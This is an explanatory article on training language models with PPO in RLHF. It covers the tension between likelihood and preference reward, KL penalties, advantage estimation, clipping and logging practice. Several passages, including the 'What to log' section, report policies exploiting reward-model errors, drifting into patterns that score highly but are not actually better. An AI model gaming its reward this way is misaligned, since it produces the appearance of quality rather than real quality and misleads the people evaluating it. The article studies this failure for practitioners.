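# PPO in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the conflict between likelihood and preference reward

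## From predicting text to earning a preference reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text from a large corpus. First, people write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare the model's answers, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Finally, the language model trains on its own answers, with the score as its reward. The classic algorithm for this last step is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

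*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this recipe to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated to September 2026, still describes it as the foundation of modern RLHF, although developers now combine it with other stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The recipe creates a tension because one set of weights has to serve two purposes. The model first learns to make human-written text probable and then learns to make well-scored answers probable.

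### Learning by likelihood

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function (exponentiate every number, then divide by the total) turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

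$$\pi(x) = \prod_{t} \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage has probability 0.09. Its log probability is −2.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to optimise.

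Pretraining adjusts the weights to maximise the average log probability of a corpus, its log-likelihood:

$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

The formula has no term for quality. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that its gradient reinforces every token with the same weight, however good or useful the surrounding text is. A high-probability passage is therefore typical, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, distinguishes from being correct. Lambert shows the effect in a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian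 calendar. The output resembles text on the web, but very little of it is an answer. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" with what users want.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by changing the text and keeping the loss. The data are now pairs of a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y$, and the usual practice is to leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions:

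$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage and made 16 passes over the data. Judged by loss on held-out answers, the models began to overfit after one pass, but further passes improved both their reward model scores and the ratings people gave them. Likelihood and preference had therefore diverged before any reinforcement learning began. This may not always happen, since the dataset was small and repeated many times, but the result shows that a better likelihood on example answers is an unreliable sign that people will like a model more.

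### Turning comparisons into a reward

Example answers take a lot of work to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the output of several models, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset keeps this comparison as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, which does not show whether accuracy, caution or mere length decided the preference.

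A reward model turns such triples into a score. It is usually a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are a coin toss. A score gap of 1 means a predicted preference of about 73% for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises the negative log probability of the choices people made:

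$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the answer the person chose 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. This is also a maximum-likelihood fit, but it maximizes the likelihood of people's choices rather than of text.

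Only differences between scores matter in this loss, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. The difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person will prefer the first to the second, so reward, like log probability, is measured in nats.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They kept all the pairs from a prompt together in training because a reward model trained on shuffled pairs overfitted in a single pass. In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.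 The reward model was therefore about as good a guide to a labeller's choices as another labeller would be, but it still made many wrong predictions that an optimiser could exploit.

### KL divergence in both directions

The last step needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

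The KL divergence KL($P$‖$Q$) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average over $P$, so the order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A frozen reference model, π_ref, gives each a probability of 0.5, while the trained policy, π, gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.64 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 1.61. If the policy gives B zero probability, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to 0.69, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) becomes infinite.

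Researchers call KL divergence *forward* when the fixed distribution comes first and *reverse* when the policy does. Forward KL penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to outputs that the fixed distribution produces, while reverse KL penalizes it for producing outputs that the fixed distribution makes improbable and penalizes omissions only lightly.

Training a model to maximise log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the corpus to the model. Wang and colleagues prove this by showing that KL(data‖π) equals a constant, which depends only on the data, minus the average log probability that π assigns to the data.

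The penalty in RLHF is normally reverse KL, which is easy to estimate because it needs only the policy's own samples. The direction can also affect results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions on mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the policy more varied than was useful. This result comes from one small model on one kind of task, and variety is worth more in open-ended writing.

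### The combined objective

Ouyang and colleagues put the pieces together in a single quantity to maximise:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The prompts in $D$, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, don't include human answers. For each prompt, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The reference model is the SFT model.

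The expected value of the reward $r(x,y)$ rises whenever probability moves from lower-scored answers to higher-scored ones. Its calculation uses no human-written text. If this were the only objective, the best policy would always give each prompt its single top-scoring answer.

The β term lowers the reward for answers that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Score differences and log-ratios are both in nats, and β sets how much reward the policy loses per nat of log-ratio. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become about 22,000 times as probable (10 nats) loses one point of reward. A one-point advantage in score raises the predicted chance that an answer is preferred from 50% to 73%. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is β times KL(π‖π_ref). It gives the policy two incentives, to keep its answers varied and to give answers that are probable under the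 reference model.

If γ is zero, the best possible policy has a known form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore has a target distribution, as likelihood training does, but the target is a reweighted SFT model rather than the distribution of text that people wrote.

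The γ term is the same objective used in pretraining. It rises when the policy gives more probability to documents from the pretraining corpus, regardless of how the reward model would score them. Ouyang and colleagues call the method "PPO" when γ is zero and "PPO-ptx" when it is not. They added the term to fix drops in performance on public language benchmarks, an example of what they call an "alignment tax".

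### Three meanings of likelihood

In discussions of RLHF the word "likelihood" can refer to three different quantities, and a claim about one may be false of another.

| Text whose probability is in question | Model that assigns the probability | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The policy | Pretraining, and the γ term |
| SFT answers | The policy | The SFT stage only |
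| The policy's own samples | The reference model | The KL penalty, with weight β |

The combined objective has no term for the SFT answers. They influence the last stage only through the reference model, which was trained on them. A policy can move away from the exact wording of those answers and still produce text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

The penalty is computed on the policy's own samples, which provide different evidence from a fixed text. A policy that answered every prompt with the same bland sentence might score very well under the reference model's probabilities while the probability it gave to the labellers' varied answers collapsed. The penalty also applies only to prompts in $D$, so it doesn't directly measure how the model's predictions have changed on a French newspaper or a page of code. The γ term fills this gap.

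The source of the text also affects what training can correct. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) contrasts training on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning on the policy's own output, where most of the gradient comes from sequences that are already probable. A document in a fixed dataset contributes to the likelihood gradient even if the model now assigns it a very low probability. In reinforcement learning, an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing is rarely sampled, so the reward has little chance to make it more probable again.

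### The conflict

*Select and Improve* (2026) compares the objectives of likelihood training and reward training. SFT sums log π(y|x) over provided answers, while reinforcement learning sums the expected reward of answers sampled from π. The likelihood objective is highest when the policy reproduces the frequencies of both good and bad text, but the reward is highest when the policy produces only answers that score well.

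Probabilities must add up to one, so likelihood and preference reward can conflict at a single point in a text. Lambert mentions that a pretrained model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with another question, about Germany, because lists of questions look like that. A person asking the question wants the answer "Paris". Suppose, for illustration, that another question follows 70% of the time in the corpus and an answer 30%. The policy with the highest likelihood copies those proportions and has an average log-likelihood of −0.61 nats at this point. A policy that answers 99% of the time has an average of −3.23. It is a better assistant but predicts the corpus less well, and no single pair of probabilities is best for both purposes.

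The conflict is less direct in later models, which mark the user's turn with special tokens that ordinary web pages lack. A policy could in principle answer questions after those tokens and continue lists elsewhere. But the same weights compute both predictions, so changing one can disturb the other. A training step that raises the preference reward can therefore lower the probability of ordinary text, and vice versa. The coefficients β and γ set the balance between the two.

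## How a PPO update is computed

The reward part of the combined objective has no direct gradient. The score depends on which tokens the policy happened to sample, and nobody can differentiate a score through a discrete choice of tokens. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem because they need only the gradient of the sampled tokens' log probabilities. Lambert derives the formula:

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

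Here $A_t$ is the *advantage* of token $t$, which measures how much better the response turned out with this token than the policy's average from the same point. The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The gradient of the likelihood objective has the same form, but it uses corpus text instead of the policy's samples and gives every token a weight of 1.

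The formula would still be correct on average if it used the raw return (the total reward from token $t$ onwards) instead of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled token changes the expected gradient by $-b\sum_a \pi(a)\nabla\log\pi(a) = -b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a) = 0$, since probabilities add up to one. But a well-chosen baseline greatly reduces noise. If all the answers to an easy prompt score between 4 and 5, raw scores push up the probability of every answer in the sample, including the worst. With a baseline of 4.5, the update raises the probability of answers that score above 4.5 and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

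### From simulated robots to language models

PPO was first used in robotics simulations and Atari games. Taking several gradient steps on each batch makes better use of samples, which take a lot of computation to collect, but with the plain policy gradient this often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), put a hard limit on the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) replaced that limit with a simple clipping rule. It compared clipping, a KL penalty and no limit on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with a range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL-penalised version averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39,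 mainly because of a very low score on one task. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence for the best clip range in a language model, although 0.2 remains a common choice.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied PPO to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It treated each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and used a reward model trained on human choices in place of a game score. It also added the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. People preferred continuations from a model trained with 5,000 comparisons over those from the original model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

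In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) moved to larger models, training ones with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues also gave the critic, the network that estimates expected return, its own weights, because early updates to a critic that shared the policy's weights could partly destroy the pretrained policy. This kind of damage comes from PPO's training method and would occur even with a perfect reward model.

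### The four models

InstructGPT's training followed the same design. A PPO run for a language model normally keeps four networks available:

| Model | Work in each iteration | Usual starting weights | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | Generates responses | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model, π_ref | Gives log probabilities for the policy's tokens | SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Gives each finished response one score | SFT model with a new output layer, trained on comparisons | No |
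| Critic, V | Estimates the expected return at each token | Reward model | Yes |

The other models PPO uses can each be as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work with open models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Even on machines with eight H100 GPUs, they moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory for the largest run.

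### Sampling, scoring and subtracting the penalty

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a response to each prompt token by token, and the program stores the log probability of every sampled token. These stored values represent the *old policy*, π_old, for the rest of the iteration, so the updates do not need a fifth network.

The reward model then scores each finished response once, at the final token, a special marker that ends the text. Its outputs at earlier tokens are not meaningful, because its training loss used only the final token's output. Huang and colleagues found that these earlier outputs were almost always negative. A response that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score, so they gave it −1, following what they believed to be the original practice. This also discourages responses that never end.

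Next, the reference model computes the log probability of each token in the response. The program subtracts the KL penalty token by token and adds the score at the last token, $T$:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so these rewards add up to the score minus β times the log-ratio for the full response, as in the combined objective. A single token's penalty is negative when the policy assigns that token a lower probability than the reference model does, which gives the policy a small bonus.

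For example, suppose a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.5, 0 and 1.0 and a score of 1.2, with β = 0.02. The first token's reward is −0.02 × 0.5 = −0.01, the second's is 0 and the third's is 1.2 − 0.02 × 1.0 = 1.18. In total, the penalty subtracts only 0.03 from the score.

### Estimating values and advantages

A single score for a full response does not show how much each token contributed. The critic therefore estimates, before each token, the total reward still to come. Suppose its values for the example are 0.8 before the first token, 0.9 before the second and 1.0 before the third. The value after the response ends is 0 because no reward remains.

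Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these values into advantages. It first computes the critic's one-step error at each token:

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

This is the reward for the token plus any change in the expected future return. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, but RLHF sets it to 1, so it drops out of the formula. Lambert's reason is that the score applies to the response as a whole, and there is no principled ground for giving some tokens less credit because they came earlier. GAE then adds up the errors from each token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at every step:

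$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The second form is the one programs use, working backwards from the last token. With λ = 0.95, the example gives:

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward $R_t$ | Value $V_t$ | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.8 | −0.01 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.271 ≈ 0.347 |
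| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.271 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.0 | 1.18 + 0 − 1.0 = 0.18 | 0.18 |

The first token has the largest advantage, even though its own reward is negative, because the response's total reward was higher than the critic predicted at the start. The update will make all three tokens more probable. If β were 0.5 and the critic's values were unchanged, the rewards would be −0.25, 0 and 0.7, and all three advantages would be negative. The update would then make the same response less probable, even with the same preference score. The example exaggerates the lasting effect, because a critic trained under the heavier penalty would soon predict lower returns, but it shows where in the calculation the penalty can outweigh the preference reward.

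Lowering λ reduces noise but can add bias. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual return minus the critic's value. This estimate is right on average even with a poor critic, but it is very noisy. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the one-step error, which is much less noisy, but any mistake in the critic biases the gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, showed that a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. They considered bias more dangerous than noise because more samples reduce noise but not bias.

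The experiments used simulated walking robots, which receive rewards throughout an episode, whereas a language model's score comes only at the end. With λ = 0.95, an error at the last token counts toward the advantage estimate of a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The score therefore affects the training of early tokens in a long answer almost entirely through changes in the critic's values along the way.

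Most implementations then *whiten* the advantages, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps update sizes steady, but it also makes each token's advantage relative to the rest of the batch. If the three tokens above made up a full batch, whitening would change their advantages to about 1.19, 0.07 and −1.26, and the update would lower the last token's probability. In a real batch, with thousands of tokens from hundreds of responses, the shift is usually smaller.

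### Taking clipped policy steps

The policy now takes several gradient steps on the batch. After the first, its weights no longer match those that produced the samples. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

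The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose that after a few steps the first token in the example is 1.3 times as probable as it was at sampling. Its advantage is 0.347, so the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.347 ≈ 0.451 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.347 ≈ 0.416. The minimum is the clipped term, which does not change when a small change in the weights changes ρ, so the gradient from this token is zero.

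If the advantage were −0.347, the two terms would be −0.451 and −0.416. The minimum would be the unclipped term, and the update would lower the token's probability as normal. Clipping thus removes the gradient only when the probability has already moved far enough in the direction that the advantage favours:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | Zero gradient |
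| Negative advantage | Zero gradient | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

The ratio is 1 at the first step on each batch because the old and current policies are identical, so that step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Clipping therefore matters only if the run takes more than one step per batch. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice.

Limiting the probability ratio affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Lambert points out that this can limit how much the policy learns from rare but important tokens, such as the start of a reasoning step it seldom takes, because they stop contributing to the gradient after a tiny absolute change in probability.

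### Fitting the critic

The critic trains on the same batch. Its target at each token is the old value plus the advantage before whitening, which comes to about 1.147, 1.171 and 1.18 in the example. The loss is the squared difference between the new prediction and the target:

$$L^{V} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_t - (V_t^{\text{old}} + \hat{A}_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

Lambert's example code uses the actual return as the target instead, which is the case λ = 1.

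Many implementations also clip the critic. They compute a second squared error with the new prediction held within 0.2 of the old one, and keep the larger of the two errors. At the first token, where the old value was 0.8, the gradient becomes zero once the prediction passes 1.0, even though the target is 1.147. The critic then can't move closer to the target until a later batch, so it may lag when the policy's returns change quickly.

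After the last step, the program discards the batch, and the current policy becomes the old policy for the next iteration, which begins with fresh responses.

### Why clipping does not limit total drift

Clipping uses the ratio between the current policy's probabilities and those of the policy at the start of the iteration, so the comparison resets every iteration. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per iteration, it can go from 1% to 95% in 25 iterations without the ratio ever leaving the permitted range, and InstructGPT's run had 500 iterations. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same frozen reference model, so the penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from that model.

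Clipping is also a loose limit within a single iteration. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule as removing the incentive to push the ratio outside the range, which only approximates a trust region. A large step can move a token's ratio past the edge of the range, and updates for other tokens can then move it further, because the same weights determine every token's probability. The rule also applies to each token separately. If every token in a 50-token answer becomes 1.2 times as probable, the whole answer becomes about 9,100 times as probable.

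Huang and colleagues' experiments show how far a clipped policy can drift from the SFT model. In two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model and a clip range of 0.2, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85 nats. Responses were at most 53 tokens long, so the drift averaged roughly 1 nat or more per token. With β = 0.05, the KL penalties came to about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the gains in score were large enough to offset them. In evaluations by GPT-3.5, the policy's summaries were judged better than human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Many of the policy's summaries ran words together without spaces.

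The original PPO experiments included a different KL penalty whose coefficient is also written β, which may cause confusion. That penalty measured the distance from the old policy and had the same purpose as clipping. Using it without a reference model would not limit total drift either.

### InstructGPT's settings

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT for 256,000 episodes of one response each. Each batch had 512 episodes, in minibatches of 64, and the clip range was 0.2. They made one pass over each batch (one *inner epoch*), so every response contributed to a single gradient step. With about 31,000 prompts, each prompt came up roughly eight times. The earlier summarisation runs used their samples more heavily:

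| Run | Episodes | Batch size | Minibatches | Passes per batch | Gradient steps in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarisation | 2,000,000 | 512 | 1 | 4 | about 15,600 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 512 | 1 | 4 | about 7,800 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 256,000 | 512 | 8 | 1 | 4,000 |

In the summarisation runs, the policy trained on each response four times, and clipping limited how much it could learn from the repetition. In InstructGPT's run, the ratio was always 1 in the first of the eight minibatches. In the other seven, steps on other responses had already changed a response's probability before the policy trained on it. The clip range was the same as in the summarisation runs, but clipping probably had less effect.

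### Details that replications found to matter

PPO is sensitive to choices that the formulas leave open, some of which are matters of correctness. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the same token's log probability vary from one calculation to the next. As a result, the ratio is not 1 at the first step, and the KL penalty contains random error. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off, as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

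Programs pad short responses to a common length with a filler token, and many use the end marker as that token. The training loss ignores filler, so an SFT model trained this way never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate filler token, and their final models reliably ended their summaries.

A new critic produces poor advantage estimates until it has learned, so its starting point matters. Huang and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues before them, initialized the critic from the reward model. They cite earlier work in which this kind of warm start improved the first gradients and reduced drift and the alignment tax. If that holds more generally, part of the loss of ability after RLHF comes from early updates in poorly estimated directions, and a better critic could prevent that part without changing the objective.

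Rescaling the reward has had mixed results. When Huang and colleagues whitened rewards as well as advantages, the model wrote shorter summaries and its win rate fell. Length itself affects which summaries evaluators prefer. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models' lead over human-written summaries shrank by about 5 percentage points when they controlled for length.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested many such choices on a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising them and cutting off values beyond ±0.3 made training steadier at first, but KL divergence and response length still rose slowly, which suggested that the run would fail later. Of the constraints they tried on the policy, only a penalty on KL divergence or one based on entropy (the spread of the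 policy's probabilities) kept training stable for long. This is consistent with the argument that clipping alone can't control drift.

They also found that accuracy alone was not enough to judge a reward model. Their reward model nearly reached its final accuracy after about 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

Another choice is how to average the loss over tokens. If a program first averages within each response, every response counts equally, and a token in a 50-token response has four times the weight of a token in a 200-token response. If it averages over all tokens in the batch, longer responses have more influence. Lambert shows that either method can favour some response lengths over others, but doesn't say which is better.

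Newer systems often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, because each is faster at its own job. This adds a source of error that the early papers hardly had to consider. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token because of differences in numerical precision. The responses may also come from a slightly older policy, since many systems keep generating while training continues. A common remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability when it was generated, capped at a constant so that no single token dominates the update.

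### What to log

Reward and training loss, the most obvious measurements, can be misleading. In Zheng and colleagues' run with a standard PPO implementation, the loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the later responses better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Meanwhile, three other measurements changed markedly: KL divergence from the reference model rose, responses became longer, and the policy's perplexity on its own responses fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a low value means the policy generates its text with little uncertainty.

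In the same experiments, response length and perplexity changed in similar ways early in training under every method, including the stable ones, so a change in the first few hundred steps may only reflect the kind of response the reward model scores highly. A steady climb in KL divergence and length, with no improvement in independent ratings, is a better reason to stop training. The evidence comes mainly from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on a subset of Chinese data, so the thresholds will differ for other models and data.

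The formulas suggest several other quantities to record alongside the three that Zheng and colleagues recommend:

| Signal | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model, per response | Keeps rising after the score levels off, or jumps within a few iterations |
| Response length, and the share of responses with an end marker | Length drifts towards the limit, or fewer responses finish |
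| Perplexity on the policy's own responses | Falls sharply while responses start to resemble one another |
| Score and KL penalty, recorded separately | The total looks steady while both parts grow |
| Probability ratio at the first step of an iteration | Differs from 1, which points to dropout or a mismatch between programs |
| Share of tokens with zero gradient from clipping | Rises suddenly, which suggests that steps are too large |
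| Share of the variation in returns that the critic explains | Stays near zero or becomes negative |

Explained variance is $1 - \text{Var}(G_t - V_t)/\text{Var}(G_t)$, where $G_t$ is the actual return from token $t$ and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction of it. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that predicts the same value everywhere. It is negative when the critic adds more noise than it removes.

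A failing critic can be hard to spot from the reward curve alone. If the critic gives every token the same value, the one-step errors before the last token consist only of the KL penalty. In a 100-token answer with λ = 0.95, a score 1 point above the critic's prediction adds only about 0.006 to the first token's advantage, while a log-ratio of 0.5 at that token subtracts 0.01 when β is 0.02. The opening of the answer therefore moves back towards the reference model, however good the answer was, while the last few tokens respond strongly to the score. In the logs, the policy would appear to improve the ends of its answers much faster than the openings, which might not improve at all.

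In an unstable run, by contrast, KL divergence and the share of clipped tokens jump together. The critic's error grows because returns change faster than it can learn to predict them, and this makes the next advantage estimates worse. A lower learning rate or fewer passes over each batch may help. If KL divergence climbs smoothly and the critic remains accurate, the optimiser is probably working as intended, and the reward is more likely to be at fault. Huang and colleagues' two worst runs may have had this problem. Both achieved a higher penalised reward than the other runs, and reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

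## Why the two gradients oppose each other

The conflict between preference reward and likelihood appears in the exact gradients of the two objectives, so it does not depend on sources of error in a PPO run such as sampling noise, clipping or a critic that is still learning. It appears even for a single prompt with three possible responses, a case small enough to work out by hand.

### Both gradients for one prompt

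Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible responses, and the policy holds one adjustable number $z_i$, a *logit*, for each. A softmax over whole responses turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A real language model applies a softmax at every token and has no separate logit for each response. If the network is flexible enough, the best achievable policies are the same with either parameterization, but training takes a different path towards them.

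The log probability of response $j$ changes with the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_j}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. A step that makes response $j$ more probable therefore raises the logit of $j$ by $1-\pi_j$ and lowers the logit of every other response $i$ by its current probability, $\pi_i$. Both gradients are averages of $\mathbb{1}[i=j]-\pi_i$.

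For the reward, the responses come from the policy, and each counts in proportion to its advantage, the reward minus the policy's mean reward $\bar r = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \sum_j \pi_j (r_j - \bar r)\big(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi_i\big) = \pi_i (r_i - \bar r)$$

The $-\pi_i$ part drops out because advantages average to zero under the policy. For the likelihood of written answers, the responses come from the dataset, where response $j$ has frequency $p_j$, and each counts 1:

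$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} \sum_j p_j \log \pi_j = \sum_j p_j \big(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi_i\big) = p_i - \pi_i$$

The reward gradient raises the logit of any response that scores above the policy's current average, even if people rarely write it. The likelihood gradient raises the logit of any response that the policy produces less often than people do, even if it scores badly. When the policy has almost stopped producing an answer, $\pi_i$ approaches zero, so the reward gradient vanishes and the likelihood gradient approaches $p_i$.

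### An example with three responses

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from a trained model. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C, which people wrote with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the SFT data. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The most common response therefore scores lowest, and the two-point gap between A and C means that about 88% of people would prefer C. Suppose SFT has fitted the response frequencies perfectly, so that π = p.

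| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the SFT data, p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward, r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward gradient at π = p | −0.300 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Likelihood gradient at π = p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy after one reward step | 0.489 | 0.383 | 0.128 |
| Reward gradient after the step | −0.312 | 0.138 | 0.174 |
| Likelihood gradient after the step | 0.111 | −0.083 | −0.028 |

At the start, likelihood and reward do not conflict to first order because the likelihood is at its maximum. Its gradient is zero, so a very small step in any direction leaves it almost unchanged. The step in the table adds the whole reward gradient to the logits (a step size of 1). After that step, the likelihood gradient points almost straight back, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is about −0.94 (−1 would be exactly opposite).

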